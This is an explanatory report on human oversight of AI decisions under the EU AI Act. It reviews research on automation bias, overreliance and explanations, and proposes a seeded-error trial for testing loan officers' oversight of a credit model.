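They fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28. The largest drop came between the first two steps. In 23 tasks, people only repeated an example they already had or asked the agent to "check" its own work. Neither was likely to help with the billing program. A useful test would have been to enter a charge and an equal refund for the same member, because the total should then be zero. In five tasks, people produced evidence of the defect but did not understand it.

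The bank officer's log might show that she opened every file, scrolled through the payslips and spent three minutes on each file. That would be behavioural oversight, but she would still approve the mistaken refusal if none of this activity bore on whether three months of bank statements are enough to judge a freelancer's income. Activity can also be hard to interpret. When participants fixed a silent defect, they spent about 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% when they missed one. They may have been reading and thinking, but a log would show them as inactive.

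The experiment had no prediction test, so it cannot show whether people who could predict the agent well would have caught more defects.

### Attention that fades

Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Between the rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three programs had done. Participants made extra checks about as often as before, but more of the checks were relevant and they understood the results better. One participant said that failing a task in the first round "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". People probably looked harder once they knew there were defects to find, though practice may have helped too.

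A visible failure may have had a similar effect for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct program came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, and the tasks differed, so this is a hint at most. If it holds up, an officer who has just caught the credit model in an obvious mistake will check the next file carefully, but may return to her usual level of checking after a few good recommendations.

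One participant also said that the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve much effort. A loan officer has more at stake but also more files. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents and similarly found that they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, a habit that lets silent defects through. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, so these habits may not be typical of the industry.

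These developers set limits on the agent before it started, planned the task with it, watched it as it ran and reviewed the finished work. Predicting an agent may be more useful during planning than at the end, because a developer who expects the agent to delete old files can forbid that in advance.

The largest numbers come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about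 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most such requests with an automatic check. The testers were also not risking their own files, and people may be more careful with their own work. But if someone had stopped them and asked, many of the testers could probably have said what the command would do.

### What people can do and what they will do

Work psychologists describe this difference as one between maximum performance, which is what people can do, and typical performance, which is what they do from day to day. In *Working Hard and Working Smart*, Klehe and Anderson list three conditions that bring out maximum performance, drawn from earlier work by Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli. People know that someone is evaluating them, they accept an instruction to do their best, and the task is short enough for them to stay focused. Under these conditions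 everyone tends to try hard, so differences in their results mostly reflect ability. In ordinary work, the results also depend on how hard people choose to try and how long they keep it up.

Klehe and Anderson tested this in 2007 with 138 students who spent an hour and a half comparing prices on two shops' websites. The students put in more effort under the conditions for maximum performance. How well they did was also more closely related to their knowledge and skill under those conditions, and less closely related to their effort.

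A prediction test usually meets all three conditions. It also directs people's attention to the model, which the three conditions alone do not. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned dangerous commands. If they had been asked to say what each command would do, far more of them would surely have noticed the dangerous one.

A high prediction score still shows that a person can predict the model under the test's conditions, and probably that she has learned something about it, but she may not be able to say what she learned. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, argue that people with no other knowledge to fall back on need some grasp of a model's rule to predict it better than chance. They asked 200 people to predict a simulated AI that sorted line graphs into two classes, with highlights on the parts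 that supposedly mattered. Even when the highlights were completely accurate, only some people predicted well above chance, and some of these people described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

For the bank, a low score may be more informative than a high one. If an officer can't predict the credit model when she is trying her best and has nothing else to do, she is unlikely to predict it while working through a queue of files, unless the test denied her notes or examples that she has at work. A high score shows that she can anticipate the model's recommendations when a test requires her to think about them, but not whether she will do so when she is busy and a recommendation is already on the screen. Some designs are meant to force that thinking during the work, for example by making her decide before she sees the recommendation, but then the bank has to measure what she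 does with the design in place.

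## Automation bias and the trust that explanations create

When a loan officer reads a file with a model's recommendation beside it, the recommendation can affect what she looks for, how she interprets what she finds, and when she stops looking. Researchers use several names for the resulting mistakes, sometimes interchangeably.

### One missed error, several causes

In the earlier example, the credit model wrongly recommends refusing the freelance translator's loan because it has only three months of bank statements. The loan officer lets the refusal stand. This is overreliance because she followed a wrong output, whatever her reason for doing so.

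She may have overtrusted the model, perhaps believing it was right 99% of the time when it was right only 90% of the time. But overtrust need not lead to overreliance. If the bank made her read a full year of statements for every freelancer, she might notice the publishers' payments and overturn the refusal despite her high opinion of the model. People can also overrely on a system without overtrusting it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. An officer whose manager questions every override might accept the model's decisions even when she doubts them.

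Complacency is a failure to keep watch. The officer has phone calls to answer and a queue of files, and the model has been right all week, so she stops opening the statements and never sees the evidence that the refusal is wrong.

With automation bias, she may see the evidence and still go along with the model. She opens last year's statements and finds a large payment from a publisher, but assumes it was a one-off because the model has recommended refusal. Psychologists call acting on wrong advice in this way a commission error. Automation bias also causes omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out. For example, the officer might overlook a forged payslip because the model raised no warning.

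### Wrong advice and expert judgement

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both problems and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Automation bias also depends partly on attention, since a person who has been given an answer may look less hard for reasons to doubt it.

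They found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which also affected teams. This is a problem for the AI Act, which asks only that overseers remain aware of the bias. A bank also can't assume that adding a second reviewer will solve the problem, especially if both reviewers see the same recommendation.

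The strongest figures come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. For each one, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

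| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists did better than the others but still rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. All three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that tested them only on those cases would have missed this difference.

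Part of the gap between the columns may come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists rather than wrong ones harming them. That help would raise the first column above what they could do alone. The experiment used a simulated system that was wrong 30% of the time after the opening cases, probably more often than a hospital would accept. Rarer errors might do less damage in total, but they could be harder to notice.

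A smaller experiment gives more reason to hope that expertise protects against automation bias. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that were not there. In 30 readings of the falsely marked scans, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable 19 times without the markings but only 7 times with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With so few readers, the result does not show that experts are immune. A marked spot may also be easier to dismiss than a rating of the whole image, because the reader can see exactly what to check.

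### How an explanation persuades

An explanation gives the officer more to check, but it can also lead her to stop checking, because the mere presence of reasons may make a system seem competent. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used language models as judges to test written explanations of a model that forecast a household's electricity use. The explanations raised the judges' confidence without improving their accuracy on any of five tasks, and a comparison with uninformative text suggested that the presence of text mattered more than its content. The explanations also made it harder for the judges to flag forecasts based on abnormal inputs. Because all the judges were language models, the experiment only suggests what might happen with people.

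Checking an explanation also takes effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, give the example of estimating the calories in a photographed meal. If the AI explains its estimate by listing the ingredients, a person checking it has to estimate the calories in each ingredient and add them up, which is about as much work as judging the meal directly. Many people will accept the AI's figure without doing either.

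An explanation can sound plausible whether or not the output is right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) used four-option questions from an American law school entrance exam. One of the researchers wrote a fluent argument for every option, including the three wrong ones, in the same concise style. A credit model's explanation could likewise make a good case for refusing the translator, since her recent statements show almost no income.

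The exam questions were one of three tasks in the experiment, which had 1,626 participants. In the other two, people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, 84% for the reviews and 65% for the exam. In most earlier experiments, the AI had been much more accurate than the participants, so an explanation could have raised their accuracy just by making them follow the AI more, without improving their judgement. In one of those experiments, people alone spotted 51% of deceptive hotel reviews, the AI spotted 87%, and people helped by the AI spotted about 75%.

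Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either for the recommended answer alone or for the top two answers. Another version showed the explanation for the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low. Each group had about 100 people. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, but on the reviews, simply following the AI was not enough to earn it.

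People working with the AI were more accurate on average than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy further. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer. Explanations written by a person helped no more than the AI's own.

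The average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the exam, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted more of its recommendations in both cases. When an AI is right 84% of the time, a one-point gain in people's accuracy on its correct answers offsets a loss of about five points on its wrong ones, so overall accuracy can stay the same while people miss many more of the AI's errors.

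For the book reviews, however, explaining the recommended answer made people about 5 points more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most people could easily see those mistakes, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that the participants, who learned the correct answer after every review, had become wary of the AI. So explanations do not always increase overreliance, though the gain here may have come from the feedback, which loan officers rarely get.

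The explanations for reviews were highlighted words or sentences. Among the participants who saw explanations and whose accounts the researchers analysed, 29 said they used them to read faster and 17 said they used them to check the AI's reasoning. A person who reads only the highlighted opening of a review can miss a negative ending. Similarly, an explanation that points to the last three months of statements may lead an officer to skip the earlier ones, even though those would change her mind.

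### Measuring reliance

To measure reliance, researchers compare people's decisions with the AI's recommendations. The simplest measure is the share of decisions that agree with the AI. It says little by itself, because an officer may agree with a good model simply by being good at her job. Counting agreement only where the AI is wrong gives a measure of overreliance:

overreliance = (wrong outputs the person accepts) / (all wrong outputs)

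Even this can mislead, because an officer who never looked at the recommendation might make the same mistake as the model. If there are only two possible answers, someone who guesses at random will agree with half the wrong outputs.

Many researchers therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the AI's answer and let them change their minds. This allows two more precise measures:

relative AI reliance = (times the person was wrong at first and switched to the AI's right answer) / (times the person was wrong at first and the AI was right)

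relative self-reliance = (times the person was right at first and kept her answer) / (times the person was right at first and the AI was wrong)

Suppose an officer's first decision is right on ten files where the model is wrong. She changes her mind on six of them and keeps her decision on the other four, so her relative self-reliance is 0.4. Someone who always followed the model would score 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse.

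*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) used these measures in an experiment on loan decisions. The 306 participants, most of whom had no background in machine learning, each judged ten applicants using eleven facts about each one, such as income and credit history. They first decided alone, then saw advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time and decided again.

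One group saw only the advice. A second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including which facts mattered most and the smallest change that would reverse the AI's decision. Participants could also edit an applicant's details and see the AI's new answer. A third group got the same explanations through a scripted chat. For a fourth, the chat also referred to the facts the participant had named as most important. The last group could question a language model, which drew on the same explanations and reworded them.

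| | Agreed with the AI | Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Scripted chat about the person's own reasons | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Chat with a language model | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% |

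Every kind of explanation made people significantly more likely to abandon a correct decision. Only the ordinary scripted chat made them significantly more likely to correct a wrong one, and the differences in final accuracy were not significant. All five groups were less accurate than the 70% they would have reached by always accepting the AI's advice.

Participants who used the language model showed the lowest self-reliance, significantly lower than those who used the dashboard. They also had a worse idea of what the AI had used. The three facts they named as most influencing their decisions matched the AI's own ranking less well than in any other group with explanations. The fluent conversation seems to have made the AI more convincing without helping people understand it better.

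The group with advice alone took 22 minutes on average, while the group with the language model took 62. People spent a long time with the explanations and still gave up correct answers, so a lack of effort alone cannot explain the overreliance. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth. Consistent with this, people with the dashboard or a scripted chat rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people with advice alone did, but the experiment did not directly test whether the illusion caused the overreliance.

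The self-reliance scores are also imprecise for any one person. The AI was wrong about only three of the ten applicants, so nobody had more than three chances to keep a correct answer against wrong advice. The averages for groups of about 60 people are more reliable, but a bank could not use such a short test to rank its officers.

Experiments with these measures have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Interventions such as explanations had a positive effect in seven, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices.

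### When the overseer cannot know

Most of these measures assume that a person should agree with the AI when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. Researchers can apply this standard afterwards because they know the answers, but the officer has to decide without knowing them. Following the model can therefore be her best choice even when the model turns out to be wrong.

Suppose the credit model is right on 90% of files, an officer working alone would be right on 80%, and their errors are independent. In 100 files, they will disagree on 26, with the model right on 18 (0.9 × 0.2) and the officer right on 8 (0.1 × 0.8). If she knows nothing else about a file on which they disagree, the model has a 69% chance (18/26) of being right. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should always follow the model. She would then accept all ten of its errors and have an overreliance rate of 100%,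 although no other policy available to her would give more correct decisions.

The calculation changes if she knows where the model is weak. Say that it is right about only 60% of freelancers, while she is still right about 80%. When they disagree about a freelancer, the model is right with a probability of only

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.44 = 27%

so she should now keep her own answer. It would be fair to count it against her if she knew this and still followed the model. A sensible standard for a person would therefore compare her decisions with the best she could have made from the information she had.

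The bank should still care about the first case, because an officer who always defers protects no applicant from the model's mistakes, even if she is acting reasonably. The fault lies in an arrangement that gives her no information she could use to decide when to disagree. Overreliance is therefore a fair measure of whether oversight works, but not of whether a particular overseer is careless.

In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that people and AI together did significantly worse, on average, than whichever of them was better alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results. The losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This suggests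 that people often lack the information they would need to know when to overrule the AI. It also fits the loan calculation, since people who know less than the AI will often overturn it in the wrong places. But the meta-analysis covers AI help in general, so it does not isolate the effect of explanations.

Recchia and colleagues then studied people who had good reason to defer. In their first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could ask a language model about each question, and knew that it was usually but not always right. The model was right on three of the four. Participants got 55% right before they consulted it and 71% afterwards, significantly below the model's 75%.

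Half of them also read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not raise their overall accuracy, but they did better than the others when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so the result needs further testing. It agrees with older research in which considering the opposite view reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

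The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions in the same four subjects, for $17.50 a question. They estimated how likely each answer was to be right, read the model's answer and reasoning, and revised their estimates. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final estimate. The model was again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also got a list of questions from the model that might help them check its answer.

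Participants were more confident in the model's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. The same was true of a later group who were paid $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think that people took each confirmed detail as support for the whole answer. A loan officer, for example, might confirm that the translator's recent statements show no income and feel surer about the refusal, even though the model's mistake was to ignore the rest of the year.

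The list of questions did not help. People who had it got 73% right, and people without it got 74%. Ten others, who did the research without the model, also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people who saw the model's answers, but two others scored very low. A group of ten is too small to show much.

The rise in confidence may have causes other than confirmation bias. A question that misleads a language model may also have misleading evidence online, which would make even an unbiased reader more confident in the wrong answer. Participants also moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so they did get some useful information from their research. Still, a bank should not assume that officers who spend longer on a file will have better-founded doubts.

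### Cheaper checks and earlier decisions

Vasconcelos and colleagues offer the best evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, so more people should check when an explanation makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

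The first experiment used mazes of three sizes. In the largest, with 50 squares on each side, people who saw the path accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the AI's answer. The researchers found no clear difference in the small and medium mazes. They conclude that explanations help when the task is hard enough to make checking worthwhile. But the estimates for the smaller mazes were too uncertain to rule out a useful effect.

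The second experiment replaced the highlighted path with written directions, such as "left, up, right". These contained the same information but took more work to follow. People given the directions overrelied more than people shown the highlighted path, and did no better than people given no explanation. In a small follow-up, the path changed colour where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion.

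People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last experiment, participants put a higher dollar value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

These results show that overreliance is not inevitable, and they help clarify why other explanations failed. But a path through a maze is unusually easy to verify, because people can see whether it crosses a wall, and if it does, the answer is wrong. Feature weights don't allow a similar check. The credit model's weights might accurately show that low recent income counted most against the translator, but they wouldn't reveal whether the refusal was a mistake.

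Some loan explanations could make errors easier to check. If the screen showed the income figure the model used next to the payslip it came from, an officer could spot a mistyped number in seconds. That would help with errors in the input, but not with a model that ignores most of the year. The colour change has a further limit. Software that can tell when a path crosses a wall could reject the AI's answer itself, so overseers matter most for mistakes that software can't detect.

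A different remedy is to make people think before they can rely on the AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos on cognitive forcing, such as making people wait before they see an explanation. These measures reduced overreliance, but they also made people follow the AI less when it was right. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A bank that let its officers choose the design might therefore end up with one that helps them less.

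Making people decide before they see any advice is a stricter version of the same idea. It gives the officer her own answer to compare with the model's. In the apartment experiments, visible coefficients did no measurable harm once people had estimated the prices first. Bansal and colleagues also recommend trying this approach, because their own participants saw the AI's answer at once and could hardly reason independently of it. They warn that it may use up the time the AI was supposed to save.

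In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, everyone decided before seeing the AI's advice, yet people who were shown explanations usually gave up a correct answer when the AI disagreed. Deciding first was therefore not enough to stop people from wrongly deferring to the AI. It may still have helped somewhat, because the experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately for comparison. But the officer also needs a good reason to keep her answer when she reads a persuasive explanation against it.

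### Why a prediction test misses the bias

Forward simulation gives a person no recommendation to defer to. In counterfactual simulation, she sees an output and then predicts what the model would do with a changed input. She can predict this perfectly whether she thinks the original output was sound or absurd, so the task does not measure whether she defers to it. Balancing the cases between right and wrong outputs does not fix this, because she is still only predicting what the model will do.

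An explanation that increases automation bias could even do well on such a test. Imagine that whenever the credit model refuses a freelancer, it cites three months without income. After reading a few of these explanations, officers can predict the next refusal, but they may also come to find the reason convincing. Suppose their prediction score rises from 70% to 85%, while the share of wrong refusals they accept rises from 50% to 70%. The test would show only the higher prediction score, and the bank would adopt the explanation.

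Visible coefficients had a similar effect in the apartment experiments, and the dashboard in the loan experiment raises the same worry. The dashboard let people change an applicant's details and watch the AI's answer change, which is good practice for a counterfactual test. He and colleagues did not give participants such a test, so it is unknown whether they would have scored well. But participants felt the AI was more predictable, and they stuck to their own correct answers about half as often as people who had no explanation.

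An explanation may be harmful even if it barely improves simulatability. When Hong and Roth's participants read a model's explanations, their accuracy hardly changed but their confidence rose sharply. A test that scores predictions only as right or wrong would show almost no effect, even if the extra confidence later led people to accept the model's mistakes.

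## Testing oversight against the legal requirements

A bank could offer a regulator two kinds of evidence that its loan officers can oversee the credit model. It could show that it has trained the officers, warned them about automation bias and given them a way to override the model. Or it could give them wrong recommendations and count how many they catch. Langer, Lazar and Baum describe both approaches in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* and expect compliance testing to develop somewhere between them.

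### Checklists and experiments

A checklist turns the items of Article 14 into statements an auditor can tick. Langer, Lazar and Baum give three examples: someone has made the overseer aware of her tendency to overtrust the system, her training enables her to understand its capacities and limitations, and she has a stop button. An auditor could probably complete such a list in a day, mostly from documents the bank already has.

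Some entries are much easier to verify than others. An auditor can press the stop button and see what happens, but she can't tell from an attendance sheet whether an officer now understands the model's limitations. An office that approves every recommendation could still pass every entry. A longer list might also cover the officers' skills or the length of their shifts, but it is unclear when the list would be complete. It is also unclear how often an auditor should repeat the audit.

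In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly. This is much closer to what the Act requires. But it requires expertise in designing and analysing such studies, and the results may not apply to other settings. Officers who catch most errors when they have ten minutes per mortgage application may miss them when they have two minutes per consumer loan.

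Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining checklists and experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist result isn't clear enough. But oversight that doesn't work can clearly pass a checklist. The office that approves everything would pass, so nobody would order the experiment. It might be better to divide the work by subject, using checklists for things an auditor can inspect, such as the stop button, and experiments for what officers notice and do.

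Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a bank could always argue afterwards that it had chosen the best one possible.

### The draft standards

The AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards. If a provider follows a standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Many providers will therefore probably test little beyond what the standard requires.

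The standards are late. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two European bodies whose joint committee JTC 21 writes them, took exceptional, temporary measures in October 2025 to speed up the work. In February 2026, *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, still described a single planned standard for logging, transparency and human oversight. By May, the first part of CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) dealt only with logging. Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. Germany's standards institute, DIN, published it on 7 August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and accepted public comments until 7 October.

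The draft has a clause called "Testing for automation bias" and a separate one on awareness of that bias. Laux and Ruschemeier had doubted that standards bodies would require such tests, so this is some progress. But both clauses fit on a single page, which leaves little room for a method. A clause with that title could require a trial with real overseers or just a written assessment by the provider. Other clauses cover reaction time, overload, and the functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. No clause heading mentions testing whether overseers understand the system or can predict it.

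ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is an international draft for organisations of every type. It went to a vote in November 2025, and Germany's public enquiry closed in February 2026. Because it is guidance, it can recommend tests with people but can't require them. Following it would not by itself create a presumption that a system complies with the AI Act.

Whatever the final standards require, a provider must assess its oversight measures and include the assessment in the system's technical documentation, as VDE points out. Test results would belong in that documentation, which an authority could ask to see.

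### Checks during ordinary work

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, collected practical measures in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The document offers no legal interpretation, but a bank could use its measures without waiting for a standard, and several could also serve as tests.

The EDPS recommends that training include real cases in which the system was wrong, because seeing failures can reduce automation bias. It also wants operators to have enough time for each review and no reason to fear the consequences of overriding the system.

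Outside auditors should then check how much operators depend on the system. One audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure is a reason to investigate, but the officers may have agreed with the recommendations because they were good.

When there are too many decisions to check, the EDPS suggests reviewing a sample that represents all the affected groups and includes more of the risky or uncertain cases. But reviewers usually find a mistake only after it has done harm, and applicants outside the sample get no review. For critical decisions, a second person can also review the case, and is less likely to copy the first if the two work in parallel without seeing each other's answers.

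The measure closest to an experiment comes from airport security. Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, and the screener immediately learns whether she caught or missed them. This keeps screeners alert and measures their performance. A bank could similarly add invented applicants with wrong recommendations to its officers' queues.

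AESIA is more cautious. It recommends a "forced error" mode, which makes the system produce some wrong outputs on purpose, but only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause a real one. Banks would use this mode before releasing a system and to train the people who will use it. Planting an error in live use is less dangerous when the applicant is invented and can't lose a loan, provided that the bank removes the file before anyone acts on it. Changing the recommendation for a real applicant would be much harder to justify.

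*Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), also lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. Under the same guidance, organisations should log each override and what the reviewer considered.

### A test for a credit model

A provider could combine these ideas in one test by recruiting loan officers from the banks that will use its credit model and dividing them at random into two groups. Both groups would see the model's recommendations, but only one would see the feature weights. The group without weights is necessary because explanations can do harm. In a 2021 experiment cited by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

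The trial starts with the work stage, in which each officer handles 120 applications over three days, at about ten minutes each, with her usual interruptions, targets and paperwork for overrides. Six of the recommendations are wrong. Nobody tells her to study the weights. She knows she is in a trial and that some files are test cases, but not which ones or how many.

There should be several kinds of seeded error. In one file, someone has mistyped the income, and the payslip shows the right figure. In another, the model refuses a freelancer because it has read only three months of bank statements. In a third, it approves an applicant whose debts appear in an attached letter but not in the form. An officer must be able to find each error from the file, and two senior credit officers should agree on the right decision without seeing the recommendation. The provider shouldn't use later defaults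 to decide which recommendations were wrong, because a sound loan can still go bad.

The software records every decision and override, the reason for it, the documents the officer opened and how long she took. An override counts as a hit if the recommendation was wrong and as a false alarm if it was sound. Time matters because weights that help officers catch more errors may be useless at a busy bank if they double the reading time.

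To measure automation bias, the provider needs a third group that handles the same files without any recommendation. If 20% of these officers refuse the freelancer, and 50% of those who see the model's refusal do, the recommendation has raised the refusal rate by 30 percentage points.

The prediction stage comes last because officers who had just spent an hour predicting the model would pay more attention to it at work. The officers from the first two groups see 32 new files without weights or recommendations and predict what the model will recommend. As usual, the model is wrong about half of the files, officers may not skip any, and the group that never saw weights provides the baseline. The provider should report scores separately for the model's correct and wrong outputs. It should also include plenty of files from freelancers and other applicants whom the model handles badly.

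### What each stage measures

| What the law asks for | Evidence from the test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding capacities and limitations | Prediction stage, on applicants the model handles badly | Whether the officer knows that those outputs are wrong |
| Monitoring and detecting problems | Work stage, from hits and false alarms | Kinds of error that nobody thought to seed |
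| Awareness of automation bias | Work stage, compared with officers who saw no recommendation | Awareness itself, since an officer may know about the bias and still defer |
| Interpreting the output | Only indirect evidence from either stage | Whether she knows what the score means, which a few written questions could check |
| Deciding to override | Work stage, from overrides | Whether she would override at her own bank |
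| Stopping the system safely | None | Everything, so the bank needs a separate drill |
| Authority and support (Article 26) | None | Everything |

The last row is easy to overlook. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change the category. But according to the EDPS, they had too much work and too little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. Those advisers might have done well in a test like this one, where overriding the algorithm adds no work and no manager objects.

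An auditor would have to use the bank's records to determine whether officers have the authority to override the system. She could count the overrides that managers later reversed and check whether officers who often override the system get worse appraisals. AESIA recommends recording both the system's proposal and the person's final decision, which would make the first check fairly easy.

### How many officers the test needs

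The main comparison is between the shares of seeded errors that officers catch with and without weights. If the true rates are 70% and 50%, the number of error trials needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90

An error trial is one officer encountering one seeded error. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning the test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last is the size of the difference.

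Ninety trials may not sound like many, but each officer meets only six errors in 120 files. The formula also assumes that every trial is independent, but one officer's results tend to be alike. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of errors each officer meets and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same officer. With six errors each and a correlation of 0.2, which is only a guess, the multiplier is 2.

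| Situation | Error trials per group | Officers per group | Files in both groups | Working hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% against 50%, trials independent | 91 | 16 | 3,840 | 640 |
| The same, with ρ = 0.2 | 181 | 31 | 7,440 | 1,240 |
| The same, with one error in 100 files instead of one in 20 | 181 | 31 | 37,200 | 6,200 |
| 60% against 50%, ρ = 0.2, one error in 20 files | 770 | 129 | 30,960 | 5,160 |

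Testing with rare errors is expensive because officers have to read many correct files for each one that contains an error. A provider could save money by seeding more errors, but officers who find a mistake in every fifth file will soon start looking for the next. The test would then measure how well officers search when they expect to find errors.

Giving each officer more applications doesn't solve the problem either, because at a correlation of 0.2 the test needs at least 19 officers per group even if each one judges thousands. A third group of 31 officers would add 620 hours to the version in the second row.

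Six errors are also too few to assess a single officer. An officer who catches 70% of errors in the long run would catch two or fewer of the six about 7% of the time, and one who catches 50% would catch at least five about 11% of the time. The results therefore show how well an arrangement works with officers of this kind. To assess one officer's competence under Article 26, a bank would have to collect her results over months.

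When the provider updates the model, the new version may make different mistakes, and officers may expect it to behave like the old one. If the provider released four updates a year and repeated the test in the second row each time, officers would spend nearly 5,000 hours a year on it. Langer, Lazar and Baum also ask whether a change of staff should trigger a new test.

A provider could cut testing costs by running each new version on a fixed set of old files and repeating the full test only if many recommendations changed. If officers who predicted the model better also reliably caught more errors, the provider could use the prediction stage alone after small updates. Otherwise, the prediction stage alone would reveal little about oversight. With 62 officers, the full test has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.35 between prediction scores and the share of errors caught.

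### Realism, rights and cost

Seeded errors may be unlike real ones. AESIA's examples include an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, which a doctor might spot at once. The mistakes that survive a provider's own testing are probably harder to see. A provider can make its seeded errors more realistic by copying them from complaints, past overrides and audits. It should also report the results for each kind of error separately, since people may catch some kinds more easily. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed some hidden defects far more often than others. A provider can't seed kinds of mistakes that nobody has discovered yet, so a good result shows only that officers can catch the known kinds.

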